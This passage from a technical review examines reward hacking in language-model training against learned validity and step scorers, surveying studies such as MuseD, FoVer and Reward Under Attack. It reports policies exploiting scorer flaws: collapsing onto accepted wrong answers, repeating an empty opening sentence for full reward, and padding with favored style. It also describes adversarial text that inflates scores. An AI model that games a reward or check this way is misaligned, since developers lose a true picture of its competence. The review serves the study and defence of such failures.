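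By this account, template form is close to the worst case. A premise list and a final "therefore" can be added to an answer to any problem, so if they raise the score on one problem, they probably raise it on most. The multiplication experiment did not involve a learned scorer, and extending its result to writing style is an inference. If the inference holds, developers should first fix the errors that recur across prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many verifier errors and found that final accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.

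### Overoptimization curves

In the four-answer example, the highest-scoring kind of answer is valid, but a real scorer may give its highest score to something invalid. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers to the easy problem are invalid but score 1.0 because they have an unusually elaborate template, and plain invalid answers make up 49.9% instead of 50%. As β falls, the average score keeps rising, but the share of valid answers goes from 75% at β = 0.2 to 92% at β = 0.05, then drops to 40% at β = 0.02 and 0.5% at β = 0.01.

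Gao and colleagues measured this pattern of rise and fall in 2022. Their curves are now mainly of historical interest, since they used models from the GPT-3 family and scorers of general preference, but later work still starts from them. R is the "gold" score, given by their large reward model, with the starting policy's average set to zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found

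R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d).

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and each reward model, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α_bon/(2β_bon), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

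They placed best-of-n on these curves using the formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes from ranking answers by score. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

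Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the KL divergence from best-of-n can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice. That is usually true of written arguments, but not of short answers such as "valid" or "invalid".

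The problem of reach also affects best-of-n. In the original four-answer example, the best of 16 samples is valid 84% of the time on the easy problem and 2% of the time on the hard one. On the hard problem, 95% of the selected answers are invalid but in template form.

Gao and colleagues also considered whether random noise could explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero, then the average true quality among answers with proxy score s is s · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). Noise makes the gain in true quality smaller than the gain in proxy score, but average true quality still rises with the proxy score. The observed declines must therefore have involved another kind of noise or systematic errors, which fits the contrast between random and repeated errors.

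In their experiments, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Aouad and colleagues tested their scaling law by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best true score they could reach with best-of-n rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their bound predicts. This held even when every label agreed with the large model, which suggests that exact labels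 in synthetic validity data will not remove this limit.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more recent example of a rise and fall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies on medical questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak checker, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the score was still rising at the end of training.

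### When reward rises and correctness falls

These curves show average results, but not the condition under which improvement turns into decline. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive such a condition for verifiers that accept or reject answers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, which they call accepted errors.

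Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is also the average reward, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Writing dp and dq for the changes over a very short stretch of training, the change in correctness is

(1 − q) dp − p dq.

Correctness therefore falls when p dq exceeds (1 − q) dp. For example, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, a 0.01 increase in acceptance raises correctness only if q rises by less than about 0.009. Moya and colleagues prove that, under idealized training with exact gradients, reward rises while correctness falls over some period if and only if this inequality holds at some moment.

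They also derive when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each is the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters makes that group more likely fastest. Then q grows when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows as accepted errors become more common, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases. The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. Template form could have this effect. If correct answers are more template-like than rejected ones, and accepted errors are more template-like still, moving away from rejected answers partly means moving toward accepted errors.

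This differs from the KL-regularized optimum, where equally scored answers to a prompt keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Moya and colleagues give a simple case with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. Whichever accepted answer starts out more common becomes even more likely relative to the other, though both earn the same reward.

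Simulations with eight prompts began with an acceptance rate of two-thirds and varied the starting value of q. When q started at 0.1, correctness and reward rose together. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. For comparison, if the scorer in the four-answer example accepted every answer scoring above 0.4, q would start at 0.20 on the easy problem and 0.95 on the hard one. The simulations don't establish a general danger level for q, because changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the decline start earlier or prevent it over the range tested.

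They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each task gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with two others, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so copying it was enough to earn the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen worked examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

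After 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance on test problems had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes appeared in all five runs, and a second starting model showed the same pattern. The model had correct answers to learn from, since it solved nearly a third of the problems at the start. But Moya and colleagues had taught the model the shortcut, put a hint in every prompt and used no KL penalty, so the experiment shows that such a collapse can happen but doesn't measure how often it would. Training runs against learned scorers of reasoning steps are a closer test for validity.

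### Correcting the policy with audits

The rewards alone may not reveal such a collapse. Moya and colleagues prove that two verifiers can produce the same training record even when one accepts no wrong answers and the other accepts many, if they accept the same answers and differ only in which of those are correct. A monitor that relies only on this record therefore cannot tell the two cases apart. A monitor with independent knowledge of the task, such as a solver that can check whether a conclusion follows, might still distinguish them.

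A KL penalty can limit how much the probability of an accepted error changes, but it does not determine whether that probability rises or falls. If the policy has KL divergence K from its starting point, the probability can differ from its starting value by at most √(K/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at K = 0.02 and 71 at K = 1.

Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers to check whether they are correct. They use the audits to estimate the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, and each training step also moves against that gradient. This can suppress correct answers too, because they share parameters with errors. The full method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the part of the correction along the reward gradient. To a first approximation, acceptance then grows as fast as before, and any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct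 answers.

The table gives test results for the digit task, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | Half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
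| GRPO with projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the correctness labels, since the correction ended about as well without projection as with it. Projection did help earlier in training. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of problems was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

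The method is attractive for validity scorers because it needs so few audits, but every audit in the experiment was exact. The open setting would usually require human auditors, who may also be swayed by numbered premises and so pass the same errors as the scorer.

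## What happened when scorers trained on synthetic logic were used?

Two projects have trained scorers on synthetic logic and used them to improve a language model's answers. MuseD (Li and colleagues at Baichuan AI, 2024) used its scorers as the reward in reinforcement learning. FoVer used its scorers only to choose among finished answers, which creates much less pressure to exploit the scorers' errors. MuseD is therefore better evidence of what a policy learns, even though its models, all 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, are now small and old.

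### How MuseD builds and marks its problems

MuseD's problems consist of syllogisms, two-premise arguments about categories. Every statement has one of four forms: all S are P, no S are P, some S is P, or some S is not P. A program builds each problem backwards from its conclusion. To build a proof of "all A are D", it can introduce a middle term B and replace the conclusion with the premises "all A are B" and "all B are D". It can then split either premise in the same way, using any of 15 valid syllogism forms. After N splits, the problem has N + 1 premises, and N inferences lead back to the conclusion. The program can also add irrelevant premises that do not conflict with the others.

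The category names are Greek letters or invented nouns. With real nouns, a model could conclude that cats are animals without using the premises.

The middle terms don't appear in the conclusion, so a proof has to eliminate all of them. From the premises "A is B", "B is C" and "C is D", a model can infer "A is C" first, eliminating B, or "B is D" first, eliminating C. The step score is the share of middle terms that an answer eliminates, so either route to "A is D" earns full marks and an answer that stops at "A is C" earns half. The program also records whether the answer reaches the right result, and it counts steps that are wrong, repeated, or either irrelevant or impossible for it to check.

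The step score is better evidence of valid reasoning than the result score, although it deducts nothing for wrong steps. The result score is even easier to earn. Half the judgment questions have the answer "correct", so guessing does fairly well, and on proof questions an answer gets the mark if the statement to be proved appears anywhere in its reasoning.

### From marks to a trained policy

Li and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3 8B and formed preference pairs by three rules:

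- P: the preferred answer has a higher step score and a result score at least as high.
- PN: the preferred answer is at least as good on every measure, including the counts of wrong, irrelevant and repeated steps, and better on at least one.
- R: the preferred answer reaches the right result and the other does not.

They then trained reward models that give one score to a whole answer. Most were also trained on about 270,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences. In a mix with 15,000 P pairs, logic made up only about 5% of the data. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct against each scorer with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

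The table compares the trained policies on 2,000 new MuseD problems and on five outside sets of logic questions. Step counts are averages per answer, and the last column is the average accuracy of final answers.

| Scorer's training data | Step score | Right result | Wrong steps | Irrelevant steps | Repeated steps | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 31.4% | 57.3% | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 41.1% |
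| UltraFeedback and P pairs | 43.8% | 69.8% | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 49.1% |
| UltraFeedback and PN pairs | 36.5% | 66.8% | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 42.5% |
| UltraFeedback and R pairs | 34.7% | 66.1% | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 44.5% |
| UltraFeedback and P pairs in JSON | 37.4% | 62.1% | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 45.7% |
| P pairs only | 41.2% | 49.2% | 2.37 | 1.05 | 0.56 | 19.9% |

The UltraFeedback policy is a better baseline than the untrained model, which often failed to follow the instructions for answering. The untrained model scored 0.4% on AR-LSAT, where guessing among the five options would score about 20%. Training against the UltraFeedback scorer raised the model's average on the outside tests from 19.9% to 41.1% without any of the synthetic logic.

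### Did the policy reason better?

Adding P pairs raised both the step score and the share of correct results by about 12 points. Wrong steps fell by a third, although no P pair penalized them. Irrelevant steps became slightly less common, and the frequency of repeated steps hardly changed. The policy did better than the baseline at every proof length from one to ten steps.

A change of style probably can't explain this. The MuseD test seems to have asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, with one entry per inference, since Li and colleagues report that both this policy and the baseline produced valid JSON 99% of the time. Adding a premise list or a "therefore" would not have earned any marks. But the test doesn't show how the policies write when no format is required. There are no figures for answer length, the number of premises listed or the use of formal connectives, so the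 policy may also have learned some template form.

The gains on outside tests were largest on problems that resemble MuseD's. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 86.8% on PrOntoQA and from 32.7% to 48.3% on LogicalDeduction. It rose by about 9 points on ProofWriter and by about 4 on FOLIO, whose problems were written by experts. It fell by 2 points on AR-LSAT, partly because the policy sometimes refused to choose when it judged every option wrong. These tests score only final answers, and the paper gives one figure per setting with no error bars, so the gain of about 4 points on FOLIO is weak evidence.

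PN pairs made all three kinds of bad step rarer, but the step score dropped from 43.8% to 36.5% and most of the gain on outside tests disappeared. This is probably because a policy can avoid wrong steps by writing fewer steps. R pairs raised the share of right results by about 9 points over the baseline but the step score by only 3, so rewarding right results improved the results much more than the proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the same set of answers yielded 15,000 P pairs, 11,000 PN pairs and 8,000 R pairs.

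### The scorer trained only on logic

The run without UltraFeedback comes closest to testing a pure validity scorer. Its policy eliminated more middle terms than the baseline policy, but it wrote nearly twice as many wrong steps and 18 times as many repeated ones, and it reached the right result less often than any other policy. Its average on the five outside tests was the same as the untrained model's, because small gains on four of them offset a fall from 61.6% to 35.2% on PrOntoQA, one of the sets most like MuseD.

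The policy seems to have learned to write more deductions, but not better ones. P pairs favour the answer that eliminates more middle terms. Such answers probably contain more steps, and nothing in the pairs discourages wrong or repeated steps. A scorer that mostly counted steps could therefore rank many of the pairs correctly. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and conclude only that a general dataset is necessary. The run also differed in that the policy trained only on logic prompts and the scorer trained with a smaller batch size.

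The scorer's accuracy on held-out logic pairs gave little warning. It ranked 76.0% of them correctly, compared with 79.4% for the scorer that also trained on UltraFeedback and 54% for the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, which was barely above chance. RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, was no better as a guide. Among the six scorers that trained on UltraFeedback, the one with P pairs in prose had the lowest RewardBench reasoning score but produced the best policy on the outside tests.

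### More practice on the same kind of problem

In another run, Li and colleagues kept the best scorer and increased the number of logic prompts in PPO from 6,587 to 20,000. On MuseD problems, the step score rose from 43.8% to 49.9%, the share of right results rose from 69.8% to 75.9%, and wrong steps fell to 0.66 per answer. Repeated steps doubled but remained rare, at 0.08 per answer.

However, the average on the outside tests fell from 49.1% to 42.3%, close to the baseline. PrOntoQA accuracy fell to 67.2%, below the 72.8% of the policy whose scorer had seen no synthetic logic. When the researchers replaced the original logic prompts with the same number of new ones, the outside average was 47.8%, so unfamiliar prompts don't seem to be the cause. They attribute the drop to the high proportion of logic data, which they think made the policy overfit to MuseD.

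An exact check shows that validity was still improving on MuseD's own problems, so this is not overoptimization there. A developer who ran only that check would have chosen the policy with more training and lost most of the benefit elsewhere.

### Why prose worked better than JSON

Li and colleagues collected two styles of answer. "Natural" answers are whatever the model writes in response to the problem. "Formatted" answers are in JSON and state the premises, conclusion, subject, predicate and statement type for each step. JSON is easier for the program to mark because prose needs extra processing first, which may make the labels for natural answers less exact.

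The JSON scorer ranked 94.6% of held-out pairs correctly on its own kind of answer, compared with 79.4% for the prose scorer. Yet the policy trained with the prose scorer did better by 6 points on step score, 8 on correct results and 3 on the outside tests, so choosing a scorer by held-out accuracy would have meant choosing the worse one for training.

The researchers attribute this result to prose being closer to the language that models normally produce. The scorers' accuracy on each other's data partly supports this explanation. The JSON scorer fell from 94.6% to 72.9% when ranking prose answers, which suggests that much of what it had learned worked only in JSON. The prose scorer fell only from 79.4% to 77.7% when ranking JSON answers.

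But the JSON policy also lost on the MuseD test, which seems to have used JSON. If closeness to normal language fully explained the result, that policy should have done well there. Perhaps the fixed layout let the scorer rank answers by features that have little to do with good reasoning, though nobody has checked. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar advantage for natural language in supervised fine-tuning, where it was particularly effective at teaching core reasoning patterns.

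### How FoVer labels 40,000 steps

FoVer takes its labels from formal solvers. Kamoi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write solutions to FLD×2 logic problems in symbols, and used the solver Z3 to label 20,000 of the steps. They used the theorem prover Isabelle to label another 20,000 steps from proofs that Qwen wrote for school-level mathematics problems. Half the steps in each part are wrong. The same models wrote the right and wrong steps in the same notation, so the notation does not reveal the label.

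In their two-step example from earlier, a model has to show C from A → B, B → C and A. It infers B correctly but then cites the wrong rule for C. With A → B rewritten as ¬A ∨ B ("not A, or B"), Z3 checks these formulas, each of which ends with the denial of a conclusion:

Whole answer: (¬A ∨ B) ∧ (¬B ∨ C) ∧ A ∧ ¬C

Step 1, which infers B: (¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B

Step 2, which infers C: B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C

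No assignment of truth values satisfies the first two formulas, but making B true and C false satisfies the third, so only step 2 is invalid. A label based only on the final answer would have marked this solution as correct.

In a similar, real example from the dataset, a model had to prove ¬B and cited a premise that read ¬BA, where BA is a separate symbol. Z3 labelled the step as wrong, even though another premise, ¬A ∧ ¬B, would have given ¬B immediately.

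Z3 checks each step separately and treats earlier results as true, so it can fail to flag a proof that makes a temporary assumption and never discharges it. Kamoi and colleagues therefore left out logic problems that need such assumptions, including proofs by contradiction. A scorer trained on this data might misjudge those proofs.

Steps with no reasoning also count as correct. One Isabelle solution opens with a promise to start from the beginning and proceed logically, and that line is labeled "correct". Because a solution's score is its lowest step score, adding such lines cannot raise it. A policy could still raise its score by replacing a risky inference with an empty remark.

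### What the FoVer scorers could do

Kamoi and colleagues (Findings of ACL, July 2026) compared each scorer with the same language model before training on FoVer data. In the best-of-7 tests, each scorer chose among seven solutions written in ordinary language. The figures for ProcessBench, the human-labelled mathematics test, are AUROC values, which give the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

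| Scorer | FOLIO, best of 7 | LogicNLI, best of 7 | Logic average | Mathematics average | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 39.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with FoVer | 60.1 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.0 | 44.4 | 54.2 | 64.8 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with FoVer | 63.5 | 49.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 | 85.8 |

The ProcessBench results are the best evidence that these scorers learned more than surface features of their training data. The training steps were formulas and Isabelle commands, while the test steps were ordinary mathematical prose, so a shortcut tied to formal notation would have helped little. Part of the gain may still come from practice at the task itself, because the baseline models were only instructed to answer "correct" or "incorrect", not trained to do so. Training a scorer on the same steps with shuffled labels would help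 separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include this control.

The evidence for logic is weaker. The paper marks none of the logic gains in the table as statistically significant, and Qwen's FOLIO result fell slightly. A Llama scorer trained only on the logic half of the data improved significantly on LogicNLI, from 39.2 to 46.0, but adding the Isabelle half lowered the result to 41.2. ProcessBench covers only mathematics, so there is no comparable measure of how well the scorers judge individual steps of informal logic.

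Results were more encouraging on HANS, a test designed to catch models that judge inferences by superficial features of the sentences. Best-of-7 accuracy rose significantly with the Llama scorer, from 69.2 to 81.2. The rise with the Qwen scorer, from 84.4 to 86.0, was not significant.

None of this puts much optimization pressure on the scorers. Best-of-7 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats, and best-of-7 can make any kind of answer at most seven times as common. If one answer in a thousand exploits an error in the scorer, at most seven in a thousand selected answers will do so. Reinforcement learning has no such cap and could turn the same rare exploit into the policy's usual answer.

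In one of the paper's examples, a solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step. The untrained Llama model gave the step a score of 1.00, and the FoVer version gave it 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues acknowledge that formal labels may make a scorer too strict. Under stronger optimization pressure, using this scorer as a reward could push a policy toward exact fractions and other formal habits that don't affect whether the answer is right.

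They mention reinforcement learning as a possible use of such scorers but did not try it. The project page for an earlier version, *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*, also lists only best-of-5 and ProcessBench tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a step scorer of this kind can still be gamed because it is a learned model.

### What VeriBound guarantees

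Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, offer a mathematical explanation of why FoVer's scorers work outside formal logic. Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the scorer's average error on new steps is at most

R̂ + Δ + D + 2DL + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(4√m/δ))/(2m)) + 2ℜ.

R̂ is the scorer's error on its training data, Δ is the share of labels that the solver gets wrong, and m is the number of steps in the training data. L measures how sharply the scorer's output can change with its input, and ℜ measures how flexible that type of scorer is. The KL term compares a distribution over possible scorers after training (Q) with one fixed in advance (P), and does not measure how far a policy has moved. More training data shrinks the last two terms of the bound but does not change D, the distance between the steps in the training data and the new steps.

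D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of steps. If the two never produce the same step, D equals 1. FoVer's scorers were trained on formulas and Isabelle commands but judged English prose, so D must be close to 1. The bound is then about 1 or more, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. The experiments in *VeriBound* use values of D between 0.05 and 0.30, which seem far too low for this case. The theorem therefore doesn't explain FoVer's success on ordinary text.

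The guarantee also does not hold under reinforcement learning, because it applies to one fixed distribution of new steps. A policy that trains against the scorer keeps shifting that distribution toward steps the scorer overrates. One could recalculate D after training, but the theorem does not limit how large it might be.

A second theorem covers best-of-K selection. If ε is the scorer's error rate on steps and p is the share of correct answers, Rahman and Alsharari state that the chance of selecting a wrong answer is at most

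(1 − p)ᴷ + Kε(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹ + K(K − 1)ε²/2.

A simple case contradicts this. Suppose every answer has one step and half the answers are correct. The scorer gives its highest scores to a tenth of all answers, all of them wrong, and judges the rest correctly. Then p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and for K = 7 the formula gives about 23%. But the scorer will select a wrong answer whenever at least one of the seven comes from the overrated tenth, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The theorem fails here because the answers the scorer misjudges are the ones it scores highest, and the highest-scoring answer is the one selected.

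The paper's measurements are also hard to trust. One table gives an average step accuracy of 78.6%, while another gives an error rate of 7.8% for what appears to be the same scorer. The paper also reports a score of 40.7% for FoVer on AIME, a mathematics competition, while Kamoi and colleagues report 5.2% and 12.0%.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published run seems to have trained a policy against a scorer learned from synthetic logic and measured validity and template form separately. MuseD trains a policy this way and does part of the measurement, since it counts repeated and irrelevant steps.

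*A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024) trains a policy with PPO against a reward model that learned from examples of fallacies. It similarly reports how often the policy's arguments win comparisons separately from how often they contain fallacies. But the fallacies are informal, such as hasty generalizations and false claims about causes, so the results don't show whether conclusions follow from premises.

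*Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) uses a learned step scorer in PPO and GRPO, together with rewards for correct final answers. PPO did worse than a version of DPO that used the same kind of step scores, possibly because the scores were noisy. Because the rewards were combined, it is impossible to tell what the policy would have learned from the step scorer alone.

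Other researchers have used logic scorers without training the policy. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024) trains a verifier on reasoning steps with deliberately introduced errors, then uses it to choose each next step as the model writes. *Logical Reasoning with Outcome Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) trains scorers for complete deductive answers, partly on mistakes provoked by putting false assumptions in the prompt. Both papers report better reasoning, but neither tests what happens when a policy adapts to the scorer.

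*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has the closest design. It computes an exact reward for the reasons a model cites and compares that reward with seven verifiers, each with one deliberate flaw. The exact reward detects padding in a hacked model's answers that an aggregate accuracy score misses. However, the tasks involve applying explicit policies, and none of the verifiers was trained on synthetic proofs.

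Some recent projects, including *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), compute rewards for logical reasoning with a prover or solver instead of a learned scorer. The missing experiment would still take fairly little work, because MuseD's program can already mark individual steps. The main addition would be to have the policy answer in free prose at several points in training, and to count the words, listed premises and formal connectives along with the valid steps.

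## What happened when models were trained against scorers of reasoning steps?

The closest substitute for the missing experiment comes from mathematics, where several groups have trained policies against process reward models. Because the problems have known answers, researchers can see when the score no longer matches the quality of the work. The results range from complete collapse to higher accuracy than was achieved by training on the correct answers.

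### How close is a mathematical step scorer to a validity scorer?

In mathematics, a calculation or deduction is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, so a PRM that rates correctness measures nearly the same thing as a validity scorer in the closed setting.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term PRM for models that predict whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, rather than rate correctness. These models usually learn from continuation labels, the automatic substitute for human labels described earlier. *SCAN* (2025) points out that these labels also depend on the capability of the model that writes the continuations.

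The choice of labels has a large effect on how well a scorer finds errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares scorers trained on three kinds of label. Each scorer had to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, and was graded with an F1 score that balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on correct ones. A scorer trained on 860,000 examples with continuation labels reached 40.1. Training on the same examples, with each step labelled by a language model, gave 46.5, and training on 264,000 examples with human labels gave 56.5. The order was reversed in a best-of-8 test, though the three scorers were within about a point of each other. Solver labels would remove this source of error, so some of the failures below may come from label noise that synthetic logic would not have.

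The usual measure of success in mathematics is the final answer, which is only a rough guide to whether the reasoning is valid. This matters less when the scorer's score is near its maximum and accuracy is near zero, as in some of the runs below.

The training data also differ in style. Mathematical scorers mostly learn from solutions that language models wrote in ordinary mathematical prose. Synthetic logic repeats a few sentence patterns, so a scorer trained on it is more likely to become biased toward one form. If policies can exploit the stylistic biases of mathematical scorers, the problem is probably worse for scorers trained on templates.

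### What two scorers noticed before training

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, examined two widely used open scorers with seven billion parameters each. Skywork's scorer estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used the last step's score as the solution's score. Qwen's scorer looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score instead.

Before any policy was trained, GPT-4o edited problems and solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways to test how much each edit changed the score, which runs from 0 to 1. Four edits keep the reasoning the same, and four should lower the score. The table gives the average changes in score.

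| Edit | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder statements within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

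Changes in style seem to have barely affected either scorer's scores. Qwen's scorer usually gave a lower score when a solution contained an unfounded assumption, but many such solutions kept their scores, and Skywork's scores barely changed on average. The paper is inconsistent about solutions paired with unrelated questions. Its text says Skywork's scorer reliably detected the mismatch and Qwen's mostly missed it, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen. On either account, at least one scorer missed many mismatches.

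Tiwari and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that such scorers are "fluency detectors" and do not verify reasoning. The edits alone don't establish this. Three of the four harmful edits change or remove the question and leave the solution untouched, and a solution to the wrong question can still be a valid argument. In the paper's example of an unfounded assumption, the solution assumes that two numbers are greater than 20. A checker in the closed setting should reject that line, but by monotonicity, later steps that don't use it remain valid. The edits therefore test whether a scorer checks a solution against the problem's premises. The most direct test of a validity scorer would break a single inference and leave everything else unchanged, and none of the edits does this.

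A separate test used an automated search to find text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. This text greatly inflated scores from a smaller Skywork scorer but had little effect on scores from the two larger scorers.

### Two scorers, two ways to fail

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. The only reward was a PRM's score. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, and the other used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

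With Skywork's scorer, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's AIME. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were almost always wrong.

With Qwen's scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

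Scoring a solution by its lowest step score helps explain this collapse, because a single sentence with no mathematical claim contains nothing for the scorer to mark down. FoVer uses the same rule and also labels an empty opening line "correct", so a policy trained against a FoVer scorer could easily collapse in the same way.

The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar collapse occurred without it. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave each segment of a solution its own reward and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those rewards alone. The model's answers became shorter and eventually became meaningless strings. They suggest that when the early parts of a solution score below average, training makes the whole solution less likely, even if a later part scores well. They mention the run only briefly and give no figures, but the model was several times larger than the one trained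 in *Reward Under Attack*, so this failure is not limited to very small models.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a training run in which the model's answers collapsed into empty opening phrases, even though the judge could compare them with the correct answer. They then trained new judges on data that included 20,000 truncated answers labelled as wrong, and these judges almost never accepted empty openings as correct.

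### How much of the gain was style?

A policy that gains score without gaining accuracy may have learned a style the scorer likes. Tiwari and colleagues tested this for the Skywork run on problems from the 2025 AIME, which the policy had not seen in training. The starting policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. They then had the trained policy's solutions rephrased with the mathematics kept the same, and the average dropped to 0.472. The calculation is:

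Total gain: 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

Lost through rephrasing: 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

Share of the gain: 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

They attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content, meaning whatever remains after rephrasing. That could include longer solutions, more formulas or a confident final answer. Since the policy solved almost none of its training problems, little of the 57% is likely to come from better reasoning.

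The 43% is also uncertain because the experiment did not rephrase the starting policy's solutions, so we don't know how much rephrasing would lower their score. If it lowered the score by 0.02, the average drop for the larger Skywork scorer in the earlier test, the starting score would be 0.226. The gain between the two sets of rephrased solutions would then be 0.246, and the share due to style would be 38%.

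The rephrasing may also have changed the mathematics. GPT-4o, which made the edits in the earlier test, could have dropped a step or garbled a formula, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to style. It could also have corrected a mistake, which would hide some of the effect of style. For the benchmark, GPT-4o itself checked that each rephrased solution was equivalent to the original, and people reviewed only the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. GPT-4o also has its own style, so the test replaces one style with another rather than removing style.

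Rephrasing lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by about 0.02 and those of the trained policy's solutions by 0.169. Some of this difference may come from the scorers, since the first figure is for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer and the second is for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But we would expect such a difference if training finds wording that ordinary solutions rarely contain. A validity scorer could pass a test of indifference to style before a policy is trained against it and still reward style heavily afterwards.

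### A larger policy and a better scorer

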